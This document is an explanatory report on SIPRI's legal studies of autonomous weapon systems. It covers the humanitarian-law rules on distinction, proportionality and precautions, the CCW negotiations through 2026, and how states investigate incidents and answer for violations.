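# SIPRI's reports on legal compliance and accountability for autonomous weapons

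## The two reports, how they were made and the law they rest on

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Navies have used one kind since about 1980, guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. Newer designs, especially drones, can range over wide areas and attack people and vehicles on land. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' claim that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflict zones, though not yet on a large scale.

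No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapon systems (AWS). International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to them as it does to any other weapon, and states accept this. They disagree about what IHL requires of the people who build and use AWS, and they have spent much less time discussing who would be held responsible if one killed people the law protects.

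The independent Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), founded in 1966, published two legal reports on these questions. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, October 2022) examines how the law could hold states and individuals responsible for violations involving an AWS. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, March 2023) examines what IHL permits, prohibits and requires when states develop and use one. A lawyer would need the second report first, because nobody can establish a violation without knowing what the law required.

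The two reports build on two earlier SIPRI publications. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), written jointly with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sorted the means of human control into limits on the weapon, limits on where it operates, and human supervision. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021) set out the limits that existing law places on these weapons and the human involvement it requires. The 2022 report came about because states had argued at length about what people must do to comply with the law, but had given much less attention to how to trace a violation back to a state or a person.

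### Workshops, interviews and the Chatham House Rule

Both reports are legal analyses. Bo and colleagues spent a year on theirs and drew on desk research, an online workshop on 8–10 February 2022, and background interviews with state representatives and legal scholars between December 2021 and April 2022. They thank 17 people for the workshop and seven for the interviews. Bruun and colleagues drew on papers that states had submitted to the international talks and on a workshop in Stockholm on 10–11 November 2022, which 27 legal experts from governments, international organisations and universities attended. Three people are thanked for both workshops, so the two reports drew partly on the same experts.

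The Dutch, Swedish and Swiss foreign ministries funded the first report, and the British foreign ministry funded the second. All four countries take part in the talks that the reports were meant to inform. In March 2022 Britain proposed that those talks produce a document on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons, and it then funded a study of much the same question. This helps explain why the second report mostly describes where states agree and differ. The funding is no reason to distrust the analysis, and both teams state that the views are their own.

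The workshops and interviews took place under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they heard but not reveal who said it. Readers therefore know the names of many participants but cannot match any opinion to a person. When "several" participants or "a handful" take a view, readers cannot tell exactly how many held it, or whether they were military lawyers stating their governments' position or academics thinking aloud. This matters more in international law than in most fields, because customary law develops from what states do and what they accept as binding. An anonymous remark is evidence of neither. It does show that a trained lawyer found a reading tenable, which is useful but much weaker evidence of what the law is.

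The written submissions are stronger evidence, since each has a state's name on it and anyone can check it. Unanimous agreement among the participants also carries some weight. All the participants in Stockholm agreed, for instance, that autonomous weapons are "additive to, but not a substitute for" humans in decisions to use force. But 27 people are a small group, and Bruun and colleagues acknowledge that practical constraints affected who attended. The venue limited the numbers, some smaller governments could not spare a legal adviser, and the discussion was in English.

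The 2022 report leaves out corporate responsibility and domestic administrative offences, though it describes both as important. The 2023 report covers only existing IHL, mainly the rules on conducting attacks, and leaves out ethics, other bodies of law and the details of how states review new weapons before fielding them.

### What sets these weapons apart

An AWS works from a target profile, a preprogrammed description of a type of target that the weapon matches against its sensor data. The profile might be a heat signature, a shape or a radio signal. The user supplies the profile, or accepts the one the manufacturer installed, and activates the weapon. The weapon then applies force when its sensors detect something that fits the profile, so the environment plays part of the role that a person pulling the trigger plays with other weapons.

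Suppose a commander launches a munition that circles over a valley for up to three hours and dives on any radar whose signal matches that of a certain air-defence system. Two hours later a radar switches on and the munition destroys it. The commander knew the type of target, the valley and the time limit, but not which radar would be hit, exactly where it would be, when it would start transmitting or who would be near it. A gunner who fires at known coordinates may be wrong about what is there, but has chosen the place and time of the strike.

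Both SIPRI teams base their legal analysis on this gap in the user's knowledge. A person may supervise the weapon and be able to override it, but by default it needs no human input to select a target or to strike. Militaries also value this independence because the weapon can react quickly and operate where the enemy has cut communications. Bo and colleagues add that many people set the weapon's parameters, from design to activation. They use "user" to mean the person or group that plans, decides on or carries out the attack, including commanders and operators.

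They also avoid the diplomats' usual term, lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS. They argue that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon and with what effect, more than on its design, and that an AWS can wound people or wreck property without killing anyone. When they wrote, there was no internationally agreed definition. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 nearly 130 countries accepted a text that defines LAWS. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the previous December, had already described such a system as a working combination of one or more weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target without intervention.

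The agreed version keeps the reference to death that SIPRI's researchers considered unnecessary. It also excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026), in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*. The diplomats and the researchers have similar positions on this second point, since both focus on attacks in which no human has chosen the specific target and the timing.

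### The rules on attacks

Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Some military powers, including the United States and Israel, never became parties to it, but its core rules still bind them as customary law. Bruun and colleagues therefore cite a customary rule beside each treaty article.

**Distinction.** The parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. The rule also protects soldiers who are out of the fight because they are wounded, sick or trying to surrender, so a soldier's status can change within seconds without any change of uniform.

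**Indiscriminate attacks.** Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks that are of a nature to strike military objectives and civilians without distinction. An attack can fall under the ban in any of these ways:

- The attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, as when a crew empties a rocket launcher in the general direction of a town.
- The weapon or method cannot be directed at one. The standard historical example is the German V-2 rocket, which could hit a city but not a chosen building in it.
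- Nobody can limit its effects as IHL requires. A contagious disease would be a clear case.

The first depends on how people use a weapon, and using an accurate one is no defence. The other two depend on what the weapon or method can do, so a lawyer can sometimes raise them before anyone uses it. One of the main disputes in the 2023 report is how these two tests apply to a weapon that finds targets by matching them to a profile.

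**Proportionality.** An attack on a lawful target is still illegal if the attacker may expect it to cause incidental harm to civilians or civilian objects that is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The words "expect" and "anticipated" mean that the test is what the attacker could foresee when making the decision, so a high death toll does not by itself prove a breach. This test is awkward to apply to an AWS because the decision may come hours before the strike.

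The rule on precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods with a view to avoiding, or at least minimising, civilian harm, and must not launch an attack that would break the rule on proportionality. An attack must also be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. It is clear how a pilot would comply with this last duty, but less clear who would do so once an autonomous munition is out of radio contact.

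Breaching any of these rules violates IHL, and a state is responsible for any breach attributable to it. War crimes are the serious violations, for which courts can also convict individuals. They include the "grave breaches" singled out in the Geneva Conventions and Additional Protocol I. Bo and colleagues give wilful attacks on civilians as an example of a grave breach, and destruction of property without military necessity as an example of a serious violation that is not a grave breach. Many violations are not war crimes. Merely neglecting the duty to take precautions, for example, is not a crime under international law, so a careless commander may put the state in breach without facing a war crimes charge.

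### The talks in Geneva

The SIPRI teams wrote for the diplomats and legal advisers who discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States add protocols on particular kinds of weapon to this 1980 treaty, such as the 1995 protocol that banned blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto.

Autonomous weapons came onto the agenda of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2013. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that informal meetings of experts followed from 2014 to 2016, and that the parties then created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The GGE has led the talks since 2017. In 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles. Under one, humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another requires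 accountability under international law, including through a responsible chain of human command and control. Nobody has seriously contested either principle, but they leave open which human is responsible, for what and on what proof. Bo and colleagues try to help answer these questions.

When the 2022 report came out, the GGE's mandate was to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (GGE on LAWS, 2022). In November 2023, some months after the second report, the parties gave it the more concrete task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. The Dutch chair produced a draft and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now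 support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The GGE adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Besides the definition, the text calls for states to operate these weapons under responsible human command, to limit target types, duration and area as appropriate, and to make it possible to deactivate a weapon where feasible. It repeats that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The ICRC complained that the group had mostly restated general principles and had failed to agree on prohibitions. 日本時事新聞 reported that the ban the ICRC wanted on weapons with unpredictable behaviour had wide support but was left out. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) was more positive, saying that the text did not reflect all the progress made but was enough to start negotiating from.

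The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had to decide whether to start negotiations on a new protocol. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted it drafted within a year. The United States proposed five more years of work on a non-binding document. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, so delegates had to negotiate informally, and two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

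*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. It appeared in a newsletter of Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so it is hardly neutral. In Løvold's account, the text on the screen at about two in the morning on 21 November was a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed to AFP that some countries had refused the word "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

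The parties adopted a two-year mandate for the GGE to draw up an instrument setting out how IHL applies to these weapons and how states should implement it. The GGE will also recommend whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. The new mandate goes a little further than the old one, which covered only the elements of such an instrument. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

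The consensus rule explains much of this. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, had voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. Such resolutions are not binding, and for now the law on autonomous weapons is still the general law that the two SIPRI reports analyse. The GGE next meets on 1–5 March 2027 and is due to report in 2028.

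## Judging whether an autonomous weapon can lawfully be used

A legal adviser assessing an AWS can follow the order of SIPRI's 2023 report. Bruun and colleagues ask what IHL permits people to leave to a machine, which weapons and uses it prohibits, and what it requires of people who use an AWS. States agree on the general answers, but much less on the details an adviser needs to approve a particular weapon for a particular attack.

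### What people may leave to the machine

No treaty or customary rule stops a commander from using software to gather or check information about targets, or from letting a weapon carry out part of a targeting decision. States increasingly accept autonomous weapon systems as tools for these purposes. They also agree that there are limits on this use, and Bruun and colleagues collected four reasons for these limits.

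Some rules address people. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, for example, places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which can only mean humans. Participants in the Stockholm workshop also argued that if a use of force does not reflect any human's choice, it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible, because, in one participant's words, "the law does not bite on machines". These arguments establish that a person must decide, but they don't settle how close to the strike the decision must come, since a commander who launches a munition two hours beforehand has still made a decision.

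Timing matters more in the argument that legal judgements depend on context. The rules on attacks require many judgements, such as whether a civilian is taking a "direct part in hostilities", whether the expected harm is "excessive", and whether a soldier is out of the fight. A number of states and the ICRC hold that nobody can reduce such judgements to technical indicators. The judgements also become outdated, so in their view a person must make them reasonably close to the time of the attack. Workshop participants paid particular attention to the duty to presume that someone is a civilian in case of doubt. Most thought engineers might be able to program doubt into a weapon, but they wanted this as a fail-safe to back up human judgement, not replace it.

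The fourth reason is the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision under which "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience" still protect people where no treaty does. Several states and the ICRC read it as an ethical limit on leaving targeting decisions to machines. Other states do not, and an adviser could hardly base an opinion on it alone.

The United States and the United Kingdom accept that decisions to use force must reflect human agency and that humans remain accountable, but argue that a person can exercise the necessary judgement well before the strike if the technology and the circumstances allow. Some states add that nobody necessarily has to stay in control between activating the weapon and the delivery of its payload. Autonomous functions might also improve compliance, for example by estimating civilian losses or by showing a commander what information about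 a target is missing. Several workshop participants objected that somebody would first have to put numbers on the values involved. This is a serious objection to automating proportionality assessments, but a much weaker one to using an autonomous weapon against warships in otherwise empty waters.

This reflects a disagreement about whether the limits are technical or legal. Technical limits will shrink as sensors and software improve, but no improvement will help if IHL itself requires a human judgement near the time of the strike. Bruun and colleagues ask states to specify which kind of limit they mean.

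The debate also includes decision support systems, which may, for example, propose a target but leave the decision to a person. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, published in October 2025 and reissued in March 2026, does not cover them.

### Weapons and uses that are off limits

To apply the ban on indiscriminate attacks, the adviser first asks whether the weapon is indiscriminate by nature. A weapon that passes this check may still be unlawful in a given attack, so the adviser then considers the place, the time and the target.

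Experts disagree about what counts as a "specific" military objective. Lawyers have traditionally taken the term to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified, but the user of an AWS has identified only a type of target. Some experts in Stockholm thought that a class of objectives was specific enough. The United States likewise holds that a commander may use an autonomous function to strike specific targets that the commander "did not know of" when activating the weapon, provided the weapon keeps to its target profile and a set area. Other experts pointed to Article 51(5)(a) of Additional Protocol I, which forbids attackers to treat several separate objectives as a single one. On their reading, IHL might prohibit an AWS programmed to attack several distinct targets in one mission.

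This objection has limited scope because Article 51(5)(a) concerns bombardment of a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians, so it does not cover tanks in open desert. It is also not obvious that striking each tank separately means treating them all as one objective. Neither point proves the broader reading right. The standard commentaries do not explain what "specific" adds, and the experts could agree only that it means something narrower than a "goal" or a "mission".

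Whether an AWS can lawfully be used depends heavily on its target profile. A tank is a military objective by nature, wherever it stands. A bridge becomes one only through its location, purpose or use, for example when enemy troops are about to cross it, and may be a civilian object again an hour later. Most workshop participants considered AWS less problematic against targets like tanks, because a person can judge their status long in advance. One participant thought the important question was which targets engineers can translate into technical indicators.

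The ICRC wants a treaty to limit AWS to targeting objects that are military by nature. Its example of what this would exclude is utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. A target profile that fits those trucks will also fit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. A requisitioned vehicle is also a lawful target only while the soldiers are using it.

The ICRC wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender can look much the same to a sensor as one about to raise it to the shoulder. Even states disagree about how surrender is signalled, since some regard a white flag as surrender and others as an offer to talk. The ICRC adds that using weapons unable to recognise surrender, especially in swarms, could breach the rule against fighting so as to leave no survivors. Some experts in Stockholm replied that recognition technology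 may one day match or surpass human abilities. That would solve the sensor problem, but the user would still be unable to make a judgement about a particular person when activating the weapon.

Experts at the workshop agreed that IHL prohibits a weapon that is "predictably unpredictable", such as one that "targets everything that moves". They disagreed about weapons that continue learning after deployment. At least a handful considered these weapons indiscriminate by nature because users could no longer assess what they would do. A few others thought that learning could make a weapon more reliable, as long as the state had tested and reviewed that capability beforehand.

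The ICRC is close to the stricter view. It considers a weapon likely to be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning can change how it functions after an attack has begun, in ways the user did not foresee. It has similar doubts about complex swarms, because a commander could forecast their behaviour only as a range of probabilities. As a general argument, this objection to swarms seems to go too far, since gunners also know only roughly where their shells will land, and nobody considers artillery unlawful for that reason. It matters how wide the range is and how well the user knows it, but IHL sets no standard for either.

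Several experts said that the ban on indiscriminate use matters most in judging whether an AWS can lawfully be used. States and experts have proposed keeping AWS to uncluttered areas, such as the open sea, and limiting how long they loiter. The ICRC gives two examples of indiscriminate attacks. In one, a commander sends an AWS against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. In the other, the commander uses the AWS without knowing what else might trigger it.

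### Twenty tanks and 380 lorries

An adviser cannot answer these questions from the weapon's test results alone, as a hypothetical example (not from either SIPRI report) shows. Suppose a loitering munition flags 95% of the tanks it detects and wrongly flags 5% of civilian lorries as tanks. Over a plain with 20 tanks and no lorries, it will on average flag 19 tanks and no civilian vehicles. Over a road junction with 20 tanks and 380 lorries, it will on average flag 19 of each, so half the vehicles it attacks there will be civilian.

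The weapon's overall accuracy is 95% in both places. On the plain it correctly identifies about 19 of 20 vehicles, and at the junction about 380 of 400 (19 tanks and 361 lorries). A rule requiring 95% accuracy would therefore allow both attacks, while a rule requiring 99% would forbid both, including the one that endangers no lorries. The manufacturer would have to cut the error rate for lorries from 5% to about 0.26% for the weapon to misidentify only one lorry at the junction for every 19 tanks it correctly identifies. Heavier traffic would require a still lower error rate.

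Bruun and colleagues observe that IHL contains no accuracy threshold and that an acceptable level depends on the context. The example suggests that there is a reason for this. The lawfulness of an attack depends on what the weapon can be expected to hit in that place during those hours, which the traffic affects as much as the software does. On the plain, the attack looks lawful if the commander has good reason to believe that no lorries will arrive while the munition is active. At the junction, a commander who knows the figures expects to hit 19 lorries, and it is hard to see how that attack could be described as directed at specific military objectives. With 20 lorries, the munition would wrongly flag one on average. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about that case, and IHL sets no number that would settle it.

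### What the user must know and do

IHL does not demand certainty. Commanders must decide in good faith on the information reasonably available to them. Workshop participants nevertheless thought that the user of an AWS should know at least:

- which categories of people or objects the weapon could strike in its area and period of operation
- what will influence whether and when it strikes
- which features of the environment could affect how it works
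- how and when the user can interact with it
- the facts that bear on whether the attack is lawful
- the risk of error, malfunction and misidentification.

Several participants thought it was unrealistic to expect users to know in depth how engineers programmed the weapon, and that the law does not require it. Users may need to know more about software that recommends actions than about software that only describes what has happened. It is unclear how much uncertainty the law allows. States have proposed that users be "reasonably certain" or have "sufficient assurance" of the effects. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on Additional Protocol I is stricter about identifying targets, and says commanders should seek more information even when the doubt is slight.

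**When an attack begins.** Many of these duties apply to an "attack", which Additional Protocol I defines as "acts of violence against the adversary", and each new attack requires a new legal assessment. The United States considers that one firing may be only part of an attack and that merely activating a weapon may not be an attack. Some workshop participants answered that "every shot is an attack". According to Bruun and colleagues, the earliest an attack could arguably begin is when the activated weapon starts comparing sensor data with its target profile, and the latest is when it applies force.

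The ICRC treats each engagement of a target as a separate attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. It reasons that only humans can make the legal assessment and that an AWS by definition needs no human after activation, so humans must make the assessment before activation. It also compares AWS to mines, because a 1996 protocol applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays a mine. On this view, a commander who sends a munition over a valley for three hours must be satisfied in advance that every strike it might make there in that time would be lawful. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under tight limits on targets, area and duration.

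This reasoning suits a munition that is out of radio contact. It suits a ship's defensive gun less well, because an operator who can watch and stop the gun can keep making judgements after activation. The ICRC itself says that people supervise almost all AWS this way today. The paper acknowledges that views differ on when an attack starts, so an adviser should treat its answer as a proposal.

**Whether someone must be able to step in.** Some states infer from the duty to cancel or suspend unlawful attacks that a human must be involved in real time while the weapon applies force. Germany does not think that precautions "necessarily" require this. In its view, users may rely on the weapon if they are sufficiently assured that it will act foreseeably and lawfully, and the weapon may deactivate itself where necessary. The United States emphasises the chain of command, in which one officer might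 decide that a precaution is feasible and a unit might then carry it out.

The ICRC replies that a self-deactivation mechanism does not by itself fulfil the duty to take all feasible precautions. Choosing an AWS also does not excuse a commander from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If the AWS strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, the law may require the commander to use a weapon that leaves time to intervene, provided it would do the job with less risk to civilians. This argument is strong because it relies only on the existing duty to choose weapons with a view to minimising civilian harm, not on a new theory of human control. The ICRC would still accept a weapon that the user cannot deactivate if it reliably destroys or neutralises itself and has a backup. This position is closer to Germany's than the usual account of the dispute suggests.

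Workshop participants generally accepted that the duty to take precautions in attack, as worded, does not cover the development of a weapon. Some still argued that because a state may have to cancel an attack, it must develop weapons that its forces can call off. Others saw fail-safes only as features a commander considers when choosing a weapon, and on this view an autonomous weapon without them could be lawful in limited circumstances. The ICRC wants designs that let users monitor the weapon and intervene. International humanitarian law also requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations, not only during an attack, and Bruun and colleagues suggest that states examine whether this duty applies to weapon design.

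### Scenario exercises and the two-tiered approach

Bruun and colleagues repeatedly encountered the answer "it depends on the context." They mainly recommend that states work through concrete scenarios, each with a described weapon, target and environment, and say what the law permits in each. States could use these scenarios to identify prohibited designs and uses, specify what IHL requires of the different people involved, and separate legal limits from ethical or military ones. Two lawyers who argue about "accuracy" might find that they agree about the plain and the junction and differ only on the cases in between.

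SIPRI ran such an exercise in Stockholm on 22–23 January 2024. Bruun (2024), in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thanks 22 experts for taking part, four of whom had also attended the 2022 workshop. The participants discussed variations on two imaginary loitering munitions, the Alpha-100 for use against armour and the Beta-100 for use against people.

The aim was to specify what the two-tiered approach would contain. Under this approach, states would prohibit some AWS and regulate the rest, but they have not agreed on how to divide the tiers. One proposal would ban "fully" autonomous weapons and regulate "partially" autonomous ones, while another would cover development in one tier and use in the other. Bruun's first tier would prohibit types and uses of AWS that would be unlawful in all circumstances, and the second would set limits and requirements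 for all other AWS.

The scenarios drew more specific answers from the participants than "it depends", but they still disagreed about types of targets, environments of use and some ways of processing data. They often drew lines on ethical grounds without explaining them in depth. But they seemed to agree that targeting decisions ultimately lie with humans, and that states should prohibit or restrict weapons and uses that prevent users from exercising agency or prevent accountability. Bruun proposes to base both tiers on human agency, meaning the ability to reasonably anticipate and control what an AWS does. This is sensible, though the word "reasonably" again raises the question of how much uncertainty the law tolerates.

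The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has since produced a much larger set of scenarios, *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), published on 15 June 2026. Yasmin Afina, who co-wrote it, had taken part in SIPRI's exercise. According to UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026), the compendium contains 43 scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, covering wars between states and conflicts involving armed groups. Each comes with detailed legal questions. UNIDIR deliberately left out answers so that states can compare their readings of the law without disclosing sensitive information. The compendium is the kind of material that the 2023 report called for, but states will have to supply the legal positions themselves.

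### Prohibitions and human control in the Geneva drafts

The clauses on prohibited weapons in the GGE's drafts leave most of these disputes open. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) would have states refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring systems that nobody can use in compliance with IHL. States could keep the minimum number needed for training and for developing countermeasures. Hardly anyone defends a weapon that has no lawful use, but it is hard to say which weapons those are. Before the final session in August and September 2026, the ICRC (2026) asked for two rules that are more definite: one banning AWS that target humans directly, and one limiting other AWS to objectives that are military by nature.

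The drafting of the clause on human control shows a similar reluctance. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, records that the chair moved "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from the part on existing IHL obligations to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. The move matters because existing obligations bind states even if they never conclude a new instrument.

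Delegates later changed the phrase to "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the earlier wording, according to a UN transcript, but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye stated for the record, according to another UN transcript, that it understands the phrase to create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and not to require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

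## Investigating an incident and holding the state responsible

Suppose the loitering munition from the earlier example destroys a civilian lorry on the plain, where the commander expected no traffic, and kills the driver. The driver's government complains. Somebody now has to establish what happened, whether it breached an international obligation, and whether the breach is attributable to the state that launched the munition. Bo and colleagues explain the law on breach and attribution before they turn to investigations, but a real case would start with the investigation.

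### Establishing the facts

IHL obliges states to repress grave breaches, which includes searching for suspects and prosecuting or extraditing them. States must also suppress all other violations, and disciplinary or administrative measures may be enough for those. But IHL does not tell states how to investigate. Each decides what evidence to gather and how much is enough, and few publish the details. Bo and colleagues pieced together the main types of investigation from public documents and interviews:

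- **Post-strike assessments.** Some militaries carry one out automatically after every use of force. The findings can lead to prosecution, compensation or an ex gratia payment, which a state makes without admitting liability.
- **Safety investigations.** These look for the technical cause of a mishap. In the United States one can lead to an accident investigation, with witness interviews and further tests.
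- **Administrative investigations.** Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, among others, use them to establish the facts about a wide range of possible breaches, including failings in the organisation itself.
- **Criminal investigations.** States must open one when they suspect that their nationals committed a war crime or that someone committed one on their territory.
- **External investigations.** Another state may investigate a war crime wherever it happened, and so may bodies such as the International Criminal Court or a UN commission of inquiry.

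An investigation of the lorry case could begin with a routine assessment, a soldier's report or a complaint from a nearby village. Investigators can start without deciding whether they are looking for a responsible state or a guilty person.

Internal military investigations have a mixed reputation even when no AWS is involved. Critics say that investigators often lack recordings, trust military sources over civilian ones and treat each incident in isolation. Some also say that militaries too readily conclude that a strike was a regrettable accident. On this point, Bo and colleagues cite commentary on a US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021. Outside investigators usually depend on the state to hand over evidence, unless the UN Security Council has made a binding decision.

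An AWS can make the cause of a strike harder to find. Engineers often use machine learning to train target recognition software on examples instead of writing rules for spotting a tank. Investigators can see the image that went in and the label that came out, but may be unable to reconstruct how the software got from one to the other. They may then struggle to tell a design defect from a user's malice or systemic negligence by the state. Bo and colleagues suggest giving investigators access to technical experts and assessing a weapon's opacity during its legal review. They conclude that states should not deploy an AWS that would prevent them from tracing the conduct behind a violation, because using it would probably be incompatible with the duty to repress and suppress violations.

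In *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems*, an article on the ICRC's blog, Boulanin and Bo ask states to write traceability into any new rules. They suggest that a prohibition could cover machine-learning algorithms that nobody can explain. They say that current machine-learning techniques for target recognition are not explainable, so such a prohibition could rule out every AWS that uses them.

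This seems broader than necessary. If investigators had the munition's sensor images and the same version of its software, they could run the software on those images again, then alter the images to see which changes make it mistake a lorry for a tank. They still might not know why it confuses the two, but they could establish that it does, how often, and whether ordinary testing would have revealed it. Those facts would help a great deal in deciding whether the state took enough care. A duty to keep records might therefore achieve much of what Boulanin and Bo want. It would not be trivial to fulfil, because a loitering munition destroys its own memory when it hits the target and may have been out of radio contact until then.

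The United States has argued that AWS could help people investigate and report incidents, and Britain has argued that automatic recording "might even" improve accountability. This is plausible, since a log can be more complete than a soldier's memory. But a log of what the machine did does not show what the commander knew. To establish that, investigators would need the weapon's manual, the training records and a record of who set the area and time limits. Bo and colleagues ask whether outside investigators would see the same logs as internal ones. If they would not, better records might mainly help states clear themselves.

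Bo and colleagues also argue that administrative and safety investigations deserve more attention. An unlawful strike by an AWS may result from several small failures by different people, none of which is a war crime. An investigation that starts only when someone alleges a war crime could miss all these failures.

### Finding a breach

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. Lawyers widely regard them as reflecting customary law, though they are not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits an internationally wrongful act when an act or omission attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The state must then end the breach if it is continuing, promise not to repeat it where circumstances require, and make full reparation for the injury it caused.

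The articles themselves require neither fault, such as intent or negligence, nor damage. A claimant has to prove these only if the rule that the state breached requires them. A state that must review a new weapon and fails to do so is in breach even if the weapon never hurts anyone.

Experts disagree about whether the rules on attacks require fault. Additional Protocol I provides that civilians "shall not be the object of attack", and some experts conclude that only a deliberate attack can breach this rule. The bans on indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks contain no such wording. An attacker who is indifferent to whether a vehicle is a tank or a lorry may therefore breach the ban on indiscriminate attacks without intending to hit a civilian. The driver's government would probably do better to argue that the attack was indiscriminate, since it could rarely prove that anyone meant an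 AWS to kill a civilian.

Bo and colleagues distinguish "fundamental" obligations, which are the rules on weapons and attacks, from "facilitative" obligations, which help secure compliance with those rules. The facilitative obligations are to review new weapons, provide legal advisers to the armed forces, train soldiers in IHL, and investigate and punish violations. They also apply in peacetime, so a state may breach them years before a strike. All are customary law except the duty of legal review, which binds only parties to Additional Protocol I. Many states nevertheless consider reviews good practice, according to Bruun and colleagues, and the GGE's guiding principles endorse them.

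It is hard to say when a state has breached a facilitative obligation. States have agreed on few, if any, standards for conducting a legal review. A weapon that continues to learn may need repeated reviews, and nobody has settled how large a software change must be to require a new one. States must make legal advisers available "when necessary", which for an AWS might include the programming stage. It is unclear how much those advisers need to understand about sensors and software, or whether training must cover the particular weapon a soldier will use. These are mostly obligations of conduct, which require the state to make every reasonable effort but not to guarantee success. A claimant therefore has to show what else the state should have done.

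States seldom pursue another state solely for failing to review a weapon's legality. Often they do not know about the failure, because no system monitors compliance and a state need not publish its reviews, even one that finds a weapon unlawful. Normally only an injured state can bring a claim, and a missing review injures nobody abroad until someone uses the weapon. The International Law Commission's articles do allow other states to act over obligations owed to a group of states or to the international community as a whole, but few governments are likely to start a dispute over another country's missing review.

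### Separating accidents from violations

Bo and colleagues mention the theory of "normal accidents", which holds that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems if people operate them for long enough. An AWS might hit the wrong target because of hacking, a software error, a broken part or an unexpected interaction with its surroundings. States disagree about when they are responsible for such a strike.

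The United States maintains that unintended harm from an accident or equipment malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland holds that a state must answer for "unlawful acts and resulting harm" caused by its AWS, even if the reason was a malfunction or another unexpected outcome. These positions are closer than they sound, because "as such" leaves room for a violation when carelessness caused the malfunction, and "unlawful acts" implies that a claimant must still identify a rule the state broke. They probably differ over malfunctions that nobody could reasonably have prevented, where Switzerland's wording can support a stricter form of responsibility.

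By 2023, Bruun and colleagues found states and experts converging on two conditions under which an unintended incident is not a violation:

1. It resulted from a malfunction, error or mistake that nobody intended or foresaw.
2. It happened even though the party took due care to comply with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions.

They found no agreement on whether the care must be "sufficient", "due" or "reasonable". States also speak of accidents, malfunctions, technical errors and unintended engagements, without making clear whether these terms mean the same thing.

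The first condition is a particular problem for an AWS with a known error rate. If tests showed that the munition mistakes 5% of civilian lorries for tanks, it is performing as tested when it hits one, and has not malfunctioned. Nobody foresaw the death of this particular driver, but the state knew that the munition would attack some lorries if it encountered enough of them. The state would then have to show that it took care to keep the munition away from lorries. A sensor that fails in a way no test had revealed is a much better example of an accident.

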